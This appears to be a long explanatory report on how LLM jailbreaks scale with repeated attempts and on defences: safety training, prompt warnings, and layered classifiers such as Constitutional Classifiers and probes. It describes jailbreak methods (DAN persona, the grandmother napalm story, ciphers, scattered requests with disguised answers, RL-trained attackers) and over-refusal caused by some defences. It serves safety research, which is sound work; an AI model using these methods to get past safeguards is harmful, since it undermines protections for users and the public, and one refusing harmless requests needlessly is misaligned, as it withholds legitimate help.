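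*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that both patterns can be true because requests differ in p. The easy requests break early, so the hard ones determine the rest of the curve. A request that has survived N tries probably has a p below about 1/N, so the failure rate after N tries is roughly the share of requests with a p below that cutoff. If that share halves each time the cutoff falls tenfold, the failure rate halves each time the number of tries grows tenfold. For example, 40% of requests might remain unbroken after 100 tries, 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

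The failure rate is proportional to N^−b, with b about 0.3 in this example. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a law appears if and only if the density of requests with very small p is proportional to p^(b−1). Their explanation also accounts for Llama 3 8B, whose failure rate fell faster than a power law. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

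These differences make it risky to extrapolate from a short test. A request with a p of 0.005 has a 61% chance of surviving 100 tries but less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000. A tester who sees no successes in 100 tries and records its p as zero will therefore be badly wrong. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoided this by estimating how p varies across all the requests, using a flexible family of curves called the Beta distribution. If F(n) is the failure rate after n tries, their forecast for a larger number N is:

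F(N) = F(n) × (n/N)^α

Here α has the same role as b, and a larger α means repetition helps the attacker more. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points when they treated each request's observed rate as its true p. They also found that the best attack can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text were less successful than machine-written suffixes on the first try but overtook them by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%.

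### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. His "trap model", which he adapted from the physics of glass, treats a refusal as a barrier between safe and unsafe answers. Each request has a baseline barrier, and each random variation of it adds an extra barrier of random height. The probability that one variation works is:

p = e^(−α − η/T)

In this formula, α is the request's baseline barrier, η is the extra barrier, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. This α is unrelated to the exponent in Feng and colleagues' formula. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and spread of the baseline barriers, the average and spread of the requests' susceptibility to variations, and the correlation between baseline barrier and susceptibility.

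The model predicts fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, so b should rise as the attacker keeps trying. In Biroli's experiments, it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after a few hundred. Defenders who assume a fixed b may therefore underestimate a persistent attacker. Hughes and colleagues had already noticed that their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. When Biroli used up to 100 variations per request to predict the results of 10,000, his forecasts of the failure rate for two Qwen models were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method.

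Biroli also disagrees with *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026). Halder and colleagues found that adding an optimised suffix could change the slow decline in failures to an exponential one, especially in weaker models. They argued that a strong attack gives even the safest requests some minimum chance of success. Biroli points out that any finite test set eventually produces an exponential curve, because only its hardest request remains. The change came later when he used more requests, as his explanation predicts. But he added random noise rather than optimised suffixes, so his results do not rule out a real change under Halder and colleagues' stronger attack.

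His experiments also used open models with only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which users of commercial chatbots cannot do. The automated judge was also unreliable. Human reviewers considered only 14% of the answers it flagged on one model harmful. The forecasts remained accurate with a stricter judge, so the shape of the curves is more trustworthy than the success rates.

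Biroli concludes that if two models have the same average barrier, the one whose barriers vary more is weaker against a few tries but stronger against very many, because some requests are exceptionally hard to break. Which model is safer may therefore depend on how many tries the attacker gets.

### Many examples in one prompt

An attacker can also use repetition within a single prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking extends the trick of inventing earlier turns by placing many examples of compliance, sometimes hundreds, before the real question. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, reports that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 but 256 worked consistently. If the examples were varied enough, they did not have to cover the same subject as the final question, so an attacker doesn't need to already have the kind of information they want.

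Anil and colleagues measured the probability P that the model would give a particular harmful answer after n examples. On average, it followed this law:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side shrinks as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C reflects how unlikely that answer is at first, and α how quickly added examples make it more likely. K limits how likely it can become, so a large enough K would keep it unlikely no matter how many examples the attacker added.

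The same kind of law describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability, which would make the jailbreak hard to remove without making the model less useful. Larger models needed fewer examples, probably because they learn from examples faster.

Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α, and training on many-shot attacks did not reduce α either. If α is 0.5 and K is zero, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples, but a long enough prompt still works. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes such training as only delaying the attack.

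A prompt-level control worked better: when Anil and colleagues put warnings before and after a prompt with 205 examples, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. This is evidence against relying on training alone. However, Anil and colleagues left the warnings' effect on ordinary requests to later work, and their results come from Claude 2-generation models.

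### Attackers that learn

All these calculations assume the attacker's skill is fixed, but developers and attackers can also train a model to write better jailbreaks. They can use reinforcement learning, with a judge's scores for the target's answers as the reward. But a well-defended target refuses almost everything at first, and if every prompt scores zero, the attacking model has nothing to learn from.

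*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training an attacker model with 9 billion parameters. The first trained it directly against the target. The second, from earlier research, gave it partial credit for prompts that seemed likely to work. The third, the paper's own curriculum method, started with a weakened target and gradually moved to the real one. The targets were two much larger open models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and the requests concerned chemical and other weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. An attempt counted as a success only if the judge found that the answer met every criterion for concrete technical detail.

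They first trained a separate attacker for each of several very hard requests, on which an attacker without this training had failed in all of its thousands of attempts. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 tests. Its attackers succeeded on 26% to 61% of single attempts against gpt-oss-120b, and on from under 1% to 50% against Gemma. Each of the other methods had a substantial success rate in only one test.

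The results changed when they trained one attacker on eight requests together and tested it on 39 others. The partial-credit method did best, succeeding on 60% of attempts against Gemma and 63% against gpt-oss-120b, compared with 44% and 54% for the curriculum. Direct training succeeded on only 7% against Gemma but 56% against gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because the easier requests taught the attacker strategies that also worked on harder ones.

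These experiments show that p depends on the attacker as well as the model. A model that refuses a request through thousands of attempts by one attacker may comply on a better-trained attacker's first or second. But the targets were open models, and both the curriculum and the partial-credit method need a modified copy of the target. Outsiders therefore cannot use these methods directly on a chatbot whose weights are secret, although its developer can use them to find weaknesses before release.

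### Limiting and noticing attempts

A low failure rate per attempt protects a chatbot only if the company limits the number of attempts or notices them. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who gets ten tries has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can open 100 accounts with ten tries each gets 1,000 tries, which raises the chance to about 63%.

Monitoring can help even without a fixed limit on attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned, the chance of a success before the ban is about 0.001 divided by 0.011, or 9%. If monitoring catches 10% of failed attempts, the chance falls to 1%. These figures assume that a banned attacker cannot return, so the company also has to make new accounts hard to get. *LIAR* notes that a filter for improbable text can catch randomly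 scrambled prompts, but Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, describe a form of best-of-N that produces natural-sounding prompts.

A project with many steps needs more than one success. If it requires answers to ten questions and each has a 63% chance of success after 1,000 tries, the chance of getting all ten answers is only 1%. With 5,000 tries per question, it rises to 93%.

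Limits and monitoring work only on attempts that reach the company's servers. An attacker can make thousands of attempts on a private copy of an open model and send the chatbot only the prompts that worked. Those prompts may not work reliably on the chatbot, but the company would see only a handful of attempts.

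## The case that better training can replace prompt-level controls

An attacker who has perfected a prompt elsewhere may need only one attempt on the real chatbot, so a great deal depends on how the model itself responds. Supporters of better training think developers should fix the problem there. Their argument against safety instructions has four steps:

1. Developers put a safety instruction in the system prompt because the model has not learned to behave that way without it.
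2. If a prompt can produce a behaviour, training can make that behaviour permanent.
3. A rule in the weights is always present. An operator cannot forget to include it, and a user cannot delete it or overwrite it with a message.
4. Good enough training therefore makes the instruction redundant.

The argument's third step is true of the weights, which no prompt can change. But a prompt can still change the model's output, and every jailbreak depends on this. The argument also leaves out input filters, since it addresses only instructions.

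### Copying a prompt into the weights

Context distillation is the most literal version of the second step. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) started with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt improved the models' behaviour but took up space and computing power in every conversation, so the researchers wanted the same behaviour without it.

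Training the model on the 14 conversations would have had a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next. A model trained on the list learns the pattern of counting, but it doesn't learn to start its next text with 64.

They therefore compared two copies of the model on passages of ordinary text. The original copy read each passage with the prompt in front of it, and the other copy read the passage alone. Training adjusted the second copy to minimise this quantity:

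L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is the passage, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy being trained. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. The original model with the prompt gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the copy without the prompt gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. It reaches zero when the copy also gives 90% and 10%.

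In the larger models, distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. When contractors compared the two versions in conversation, they preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation works slightly less well. The prompt contained no examples of refusals, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. They seem to have picked up the assistant's general character from the conversations. However, these tests measured ordinary behaviour without jailbreaks, so they support the second step of the argument but provide little evidence about the third.

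### Teaching the model a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for training models that reason before they answer. OpenAI first trains such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and has the model respond to requests, referring to the policy in its reasoning. OpenAI collects these responses, deletes the policy from the prompts, and trains the model on the resulting examples. This teaches the model to recall the policy and reason about it when the prompt no longer contains it. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, using a grading model that can read the policy.

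Older methods use a policy only to decide which answers are good, so the model must infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules directly and gives the model time to apply them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks o1, an early reasoning model, for payment methods that the police cannot trace, and writes the request in the ROT13 cipher. In its reasoning, the model decodes the message, identifies the trick and applies the policy it has learned, and it then refuses. Decoding helps the model refuse here, although a similar ability to read Base64 had made GPT-4 easier to jailbreak.

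OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. The commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* welcomed these results but pointed out that people had essentially designed the test jailbreaks for models without this training. It predicted new attacks aimed at the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues used forged reasoning in such an attack, which usually worked on o4-mini, a later model in the same series.

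### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Chatbots usually refuse a harmful request when the user makes it plainly. Consistency training uses that refusal to teach the model to respond the same way when the request is disguised. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and disguised them with role-play, added text or long lists of harmless requests. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They then trained the model to give its original refusal to the disguised request.

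This training reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google. The test set included some types of jailbreak that were not in the training data. But the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful, answering only 75.5% of them. Irpan and colleagues tried a second version that made the model's internal signals, rather than its words, match those for the plain request. That model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, but jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for the first version. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce over-refusal, but they did not test this.

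Consistency training also weakens the argument for keeping instructions because they are easy to change. A fixed set of example refusals goes out of date when the developer changes its rules, but with consistency training the developer can have the current model write new examples. The method can only spread behaviour that the model already has, though. If the model answers a harmful request that is asked plainly, training will teach it to answer the jailbreak version as well.

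Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained on ready-made refusals tend to memorise the wording. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the plain request, then scores the answer one token at a time:

δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | y_<t, x̃) − log π_T(y_t | y_<t, x)

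In this formula, y_t is the token being scored, y_<t is the answer up to that point, x̃ is the disguised request and x is the plain one. The model in training is π_θ, and the frozen copy is π_T. If the model gives a token a probability of 50% and the frozen copy gives it 0.5%, the difference in log probability is ln 100, or about 4.6, and training makes that token less likely. Averaging these scores over the model's own answers gives a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in context distillation.

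Han and colleagues used a new form of consistency training on three open models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters. They trained the models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. A fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded on 32% to 38% of the requests before training and on at most 1% afterwards. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model separately. Attackers trained this way succeeded on an average of 97% of requests to the untrained models but almost none to the trained ones. This is a better test than using old prompts, although the attacking model had only 7 billion parameters and a fixed amount of training. The paper gives conflicting figures for how the older form of consistency training performed under this attack, so it is unclear how much the new form improves on it. The older form damaged one model's general abilities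 much more, reducing its accuracy to below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions.

Another experiment by Han and colleagues is close to context distillation. They gave the frozen copy a system prompt containing a safety fact, such as the danger of uncut cherry tomatoes for children under two. The model in training saw only a parent's request for a recipe. They then tested the trained models on safety facts from different subjects. Their method did better than training on ready-made answers for two of three models and equally well for the third. One of the three also became more cautious about harmless questions.

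Consistency training assumes that the text around a request should not change the answer. That is true for many jailbreaks, but a shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting should get a different answer from a thief. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could learn to ignore too much. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the user asks for film dialogue in which a scammer tricks a victim. The model trained with the new method refused, and the researchers counted this as a success, but a screenwriter could make the same request honestly.

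### What Anthropic has removed from its prompts

Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's system prompts, so outsiders can see which instructions it removes for a new model. Claude 3.7's prompt contained several "hotfixes", short instructions that corrected known mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Anthropic removed them for Claude 4, which could count the letters in "strawberry" without help. The company had probably trained the new model to avoid these mistakes.

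*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes more removals. Anthropic no longer told Claude to avoid actions between asterisks or words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", presumably because the new model did not overuse them. It also dropped a sentence saying that Donald Trump was president, which the older model had needed because its knowledge stopped too early. The new model's reliable knowledge extended to January 2026. The dropped sentence illustrates the first step in the argument, since it made up for something the older model had not learned.

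The largest cut was to the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the company made the cut for the Fable 5 models. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said these models do better with a shorter prompt and that examples tend to limit them.

Almost all of these instructions concerned style, facts or ways of working. Claude no longer needs an instruction on counting letters if it gets them right 99% of the time, because nobody tries thousands of times to make it miscount. But an attacker can keep trying to get past a refusal, so 99% reliability is not enough there. Anthropic also added safety instructions in the same releases, on malicious code in Claude 4 and on child safety and eating disorders in Opus 4.7.

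New models also bring new faults. Claude 4's prompt told the model not to open its answers by praising the question. Anthropic apparently added this instruction after an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering about a month earlier, too late for Anthropic to address the problem through new training. Even if training eventually replaces each of these instructions, a developer may always need a few for problems it has just discovered.

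### Jailbreaks as evidence of a wrongly learned rule

Another argument for better training is that jailbreaks seem to work because models have learned a narrower rule than developers intended. The intended rule, "Don't help people cause obvious, serious harm", is simple and appears throughout the text that models learn from, and developers have spent years reinforcing it. Yet a model may refuse a request for a weapon in English and grant it in Zulu. A person who understood the rule would see that the language makes no difference. The model may instead have learned to refuse requests that resemble those in its safety training.

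Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A system learns a rule that gives the right results in training but differs from the intended rule in other situations. Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalization is a more modest claim, because it requires only that the safety training has gaps.

If this explanation is right, faulty training causes jailbreaks, and instructions and filters address them without fixing the cause. But if years of work have not taught models such a simple rule, the right training may be very hard to find.

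### Where refusals come from

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama 2 with safety training began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96% of 330 harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of them. That fell to 2% when the researchers made it start every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Ordinary text rarely follows a refusal with the forbidden instructions, so training can make a model look safe just by making a few opening words likely.

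A harmful answer has a first token, h₁, followed by the rest. For a request x, its probability is:

P(answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest | x, h₁)

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the model will never give this answer by itself, even if the second factor is still 1. But an attacker who supplies h₁ removes the only protection. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 then produced harmful content 42% of the time, and 57% of the time when they supplied 40 tokens.

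Ordinary training does little to reduce the second factor. The example answers that people write do not start explaining a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training never penalizes what it would write there.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 unnatural examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After further training with these and some ordinary conversations, harmful continuations after 40 tokens fell from 57% to 4.5%. On one test set, the success rate of suffixes found by gradient search fell from 66% to 19%. The model's answers to ordinary questions were almost as good as before. This supports the case for better training, because a small amount of well-chosen data removed much of the weakness, though not all of it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still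 describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method trains the model to assess the request explicitly before answering, so that the decision no longer depends on the first few words.

The first words of a refusal also result from earlier processing. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". Each time, they copied the model's internal signals at one token, in a few layers, from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, and checked whether the model then refused to explain how to make a cake. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest at the harmful word and just after it, and weaker by the end of the prompt. A model thus starts to form a refusal while it is still reading the request, so a suffix added after the request can weaken only the later signals.

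### Recognising harm without refusing

Kwon's probe showed that a model can register a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found separate internal signals for the two. The signal at the last token of the user's request depended mainly on whether the request was harmful, while the signal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers, depended on whether the model was about to refuse. A harmful request that the model answered usually looked harmful in the first signal and acceptable in the second.

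Signals like these need careful interpretation because a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts by vocabulary alone, even in a model that has barely started training. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the effect of changing the signals. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal for a harmless request and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal usually left the answer at "No", although it could make the model refuse the request itself.

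Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, then examined successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and found that they affected these signals in different ways:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Request rewritten by an attacking model | Suppressed | Present |
| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

With the first two, the harmfulness signal was strong while the model was writing its answer, but by then it had started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that signs that the model recognizes harm become clearer as a harmful answer continues.

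Chua and colleagues tried to link the two signals by training the model to activate both on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones, in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama also refused fewer harmless requests, with its rate on a standard over-refusal test falling from 11% to 3.5%.

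The exception was requests hidden in code, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. The model barely detected these requests as harmful, so the training had little to link to a refusal. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the method. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples, which matters for open models but not for a chatbot whose weights are secret.

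A developer could also use the same signals to build a filter. Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen2 and detected 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. Evidence that a model recognises harm therefore also supports building better classifiers.

### Whether the model was fooled

Some critics reply that a jailbreak doesn't necessarily show that the model learned the wrong rule, because a model can apply the right rule to false information. In one well-known jailbreak, the user asks for a napalm recipe, saying that their late grandmother used to recite it as a lullaby. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do little further harm. The model's mistake is to treat the story as true, much as people with good morals can fall for confidence tricks.

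Another reply is that a language model can write in the voice of many different characters. Training may have given the usual assistant character the right rule, but a jailbreak prompt can still replace it with DAN, a character without that rule. On this view, developers should focus on making the assistant character harder to displace.

Chua and colleagues' results suggest that each side is right about some jailbreaks. The DAN prompt left the harmfulness signal intact, so the model was probably not deceived about the request. The rewritten requests suppressed that signal, so deception is a better explanation for them. Training the model to refuse when it recognizes harm is a natural remedy for jailbreaks like DAN. To resist the rewritten requests, the model has to judge the user's story better, and often it cannot check whether the story is true. If it learns to refuse everyone who tells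 a particular story, it will also refuse people whose story is true.

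## The case for keeping several layers of control

A model that cannot check a user's story will sometimes accept a false one, however well it is trained. People who build and test safeguards assume that every protection has such gaps, so they want several protections with different gaps. A jailbreak that gets past one then runs into another. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth", a principle engineers also apply to nuclear power plants. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason. An attack succeeds only if the holes in all the slices line up.

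### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a chatbot has three layers, such as refusal training, an input filter and an output filter, and each misses 10% of jailbreaks. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the same prompts beat all three, the share is still 10%, and two of the layers are useless. Both cases follow from one formula:

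P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed) × P(C misses | A and B missed)

The second factor is the probability that layer B misses a jailbreak that layer A has missed. A new layer therefore helps only to the extent that it stops jailbreaks the other layers miss.

Even a small overlap between the layers' failures matters. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of jailbreaks, and 1% of jailbreaks beat every possible layer. If the layers fail independently on the rest, about 1.07% of jailbreaks get past all three, roughly ten times as many as if all their failures were independent. A fourth layer of the same kind would only reduce that share to 1.01%.

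In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, to find out how much their weaknesses overlap. The inexpensive methods that fit easily into current training had almost the same weaknesses. Training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Training on AI ratings and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor were both vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal signals directly, was vulnerable to only two. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

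Six of the seven techniques share a weakness, which is that a system may generalise badly from its safety training to new situations. Jailbreaks in ciphers and rare languages have a similar explanation, so more training of a similar kind will probably leave some of the same weaknesses. However, these are theoretical judgments about catastrophic failures in very capable systems, not measurements of jailbreaks. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls around the model, though they consider these controls promising layers because they work so differently from training.

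Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence for chatbots. They took a random sample of prompts from people who had been attacking a fully guarded Claude, and tried them on versions with fewer protections:

| Protections in place | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

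The input filter stopped about six in seven of the jailbreaks that refusal training had missed, and the output filter stopped three-quarters of the rest. If all the layers had missed the same jailbreaks, neither filter would have stopped any. Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because the attackers had changed many of the questions to get them past the filters.

These figures are good evidence for adding filters to refusal training, but they don't show that one of the filters must act on the prompt. Sharma and colleagues did not report how the output filter would have performed here without the input filter. In another of their experiments, output filters did better than input filters on kinds of jailbreak missing from the training data.

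The case for safety instructions as a separate layer is less clear, because they work through the same model as the trained refusals. A persona that makes the model ignore one may make it ignore the other. But the two don't always fail together. Anil and colleagues found that warnings stopped most many-shot jailbreaks, while training only increased the number of examples the attack needed.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

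Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters based on a written list of rules, called a constitution, that describes prohibited and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the prohibited list includes helping someone obtain or purify restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted list is essential for limiting over-refusal because it gives the filter harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

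A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. Sharma and colleagues also added harmless requests written by contractors. The developer can therefore produce many labelled examples without using customers' conversations, and replace them when the rules change.

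Sharma and colleagues used this data to train two language models, one as an input filter and one as an output filter. The input filter checks the whole prompt. They also trained it to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the chatbot, because a coded answer might get past the output filter.

The output filter has a harder task, since it must judge an answer that the chatbot hasn't finished. In training, each complete answer has a label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After every token, the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises this quantity:

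L = λ × L_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. For a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 has a penalty of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, while an estimate of 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.3. L_text is the error in next-token prediction, and λ sets its weight. Including this term helps keep training stable. As training went on, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced p_t with the highest estimate so far in the reply. This matches how the filter works in practice, where a single estimate above the threshold ends the reply.

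### Tests of the original system

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it and submitted 113 reports. None met the contest's standard for a universal jailbreak, and only nine had answers to more than six of the contest's ten questions. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading. Participants reworded a question until it looked innocent, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain many of the details the grader was looking for. One apparent success came from a software error that let the chatbot send up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer.

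The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller models as filters. Anthropic tested the new version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. The filters cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, so about one in twenty of the jailbreaks that beat the model's own training also got past the filters.

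The new version needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

Unlike synthetic jailbreaks, people can adapt to a defence. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its system for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. By the end, four participants had all eight answers, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that the task was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions.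 The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after noticing a successful attack.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past both original filters by scattering a request through a longer, harmless text and having the chatbot disguise its answer. The input filter could judge only the scattered pieces, and the output filter only the disguised answer. The exchange classifier closes much of this gap by judging the answer together with the prompt, but it cost 50% more to run than the original pair of filters.

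Disguises also have a drawback for the attacker, because they make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly without a disguise, but only 32% and 49% with two of the disguises. The large difference between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

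To save money, Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that screens conversations. In the final system, this stage is a probe that checks the main model's internal signals throughout every conversation. The model already computes these signals, so the probe adds little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, go on to the exchange classifier. Because the probe passes these conversations on instead of blocking them, it can be oversensitive without causing many refusals.

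A simple probe would have trouble with answers that start harmlessly. Two answers can have the same opening and differ only later, when one turns harmful. If every token counts equally, training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token this weight:

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

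Here z_t is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and a higher score means harm is more likely. The sum covers every token in the conversation, and τ controls how much extra weight high scores get. The formula therefore barely penalises a low score on the opening, but heavily penalises a high score on a harmless conversation. The averaging prevents a single odd word from setting off the filter.

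For the conversations that the probe passes on, the system combines both scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining a probe with a separate classifier works because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ran a probe and two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with one classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than pairing the two classifiers, and it cost less. This is the expected result when layers' errors overlap less, and it suggests that a developer should choose a new layer whose errors differ from those of the existing layers.

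The researchers tested four versions of the system with human attackers. The serious flaws in the table are the vulnerabilities they called high-risk, meaning those that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious flaws found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
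| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear. According to Anthropic, the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence that it is also safer is weaker, because attackers found only one flaw in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the original system's rate, so the difference could be partly luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, but experts outside the contest found some for the version with two separate classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

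### What the filters cost Fable 5's users

Anthropic used the two-stage design for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards when it released the model in June 2026, SC Media reported. It also changed how flagged requests are handled. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system handed those about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A user whose harmless request sets off the filter therefore gets a less expert answer instead of a refusal.

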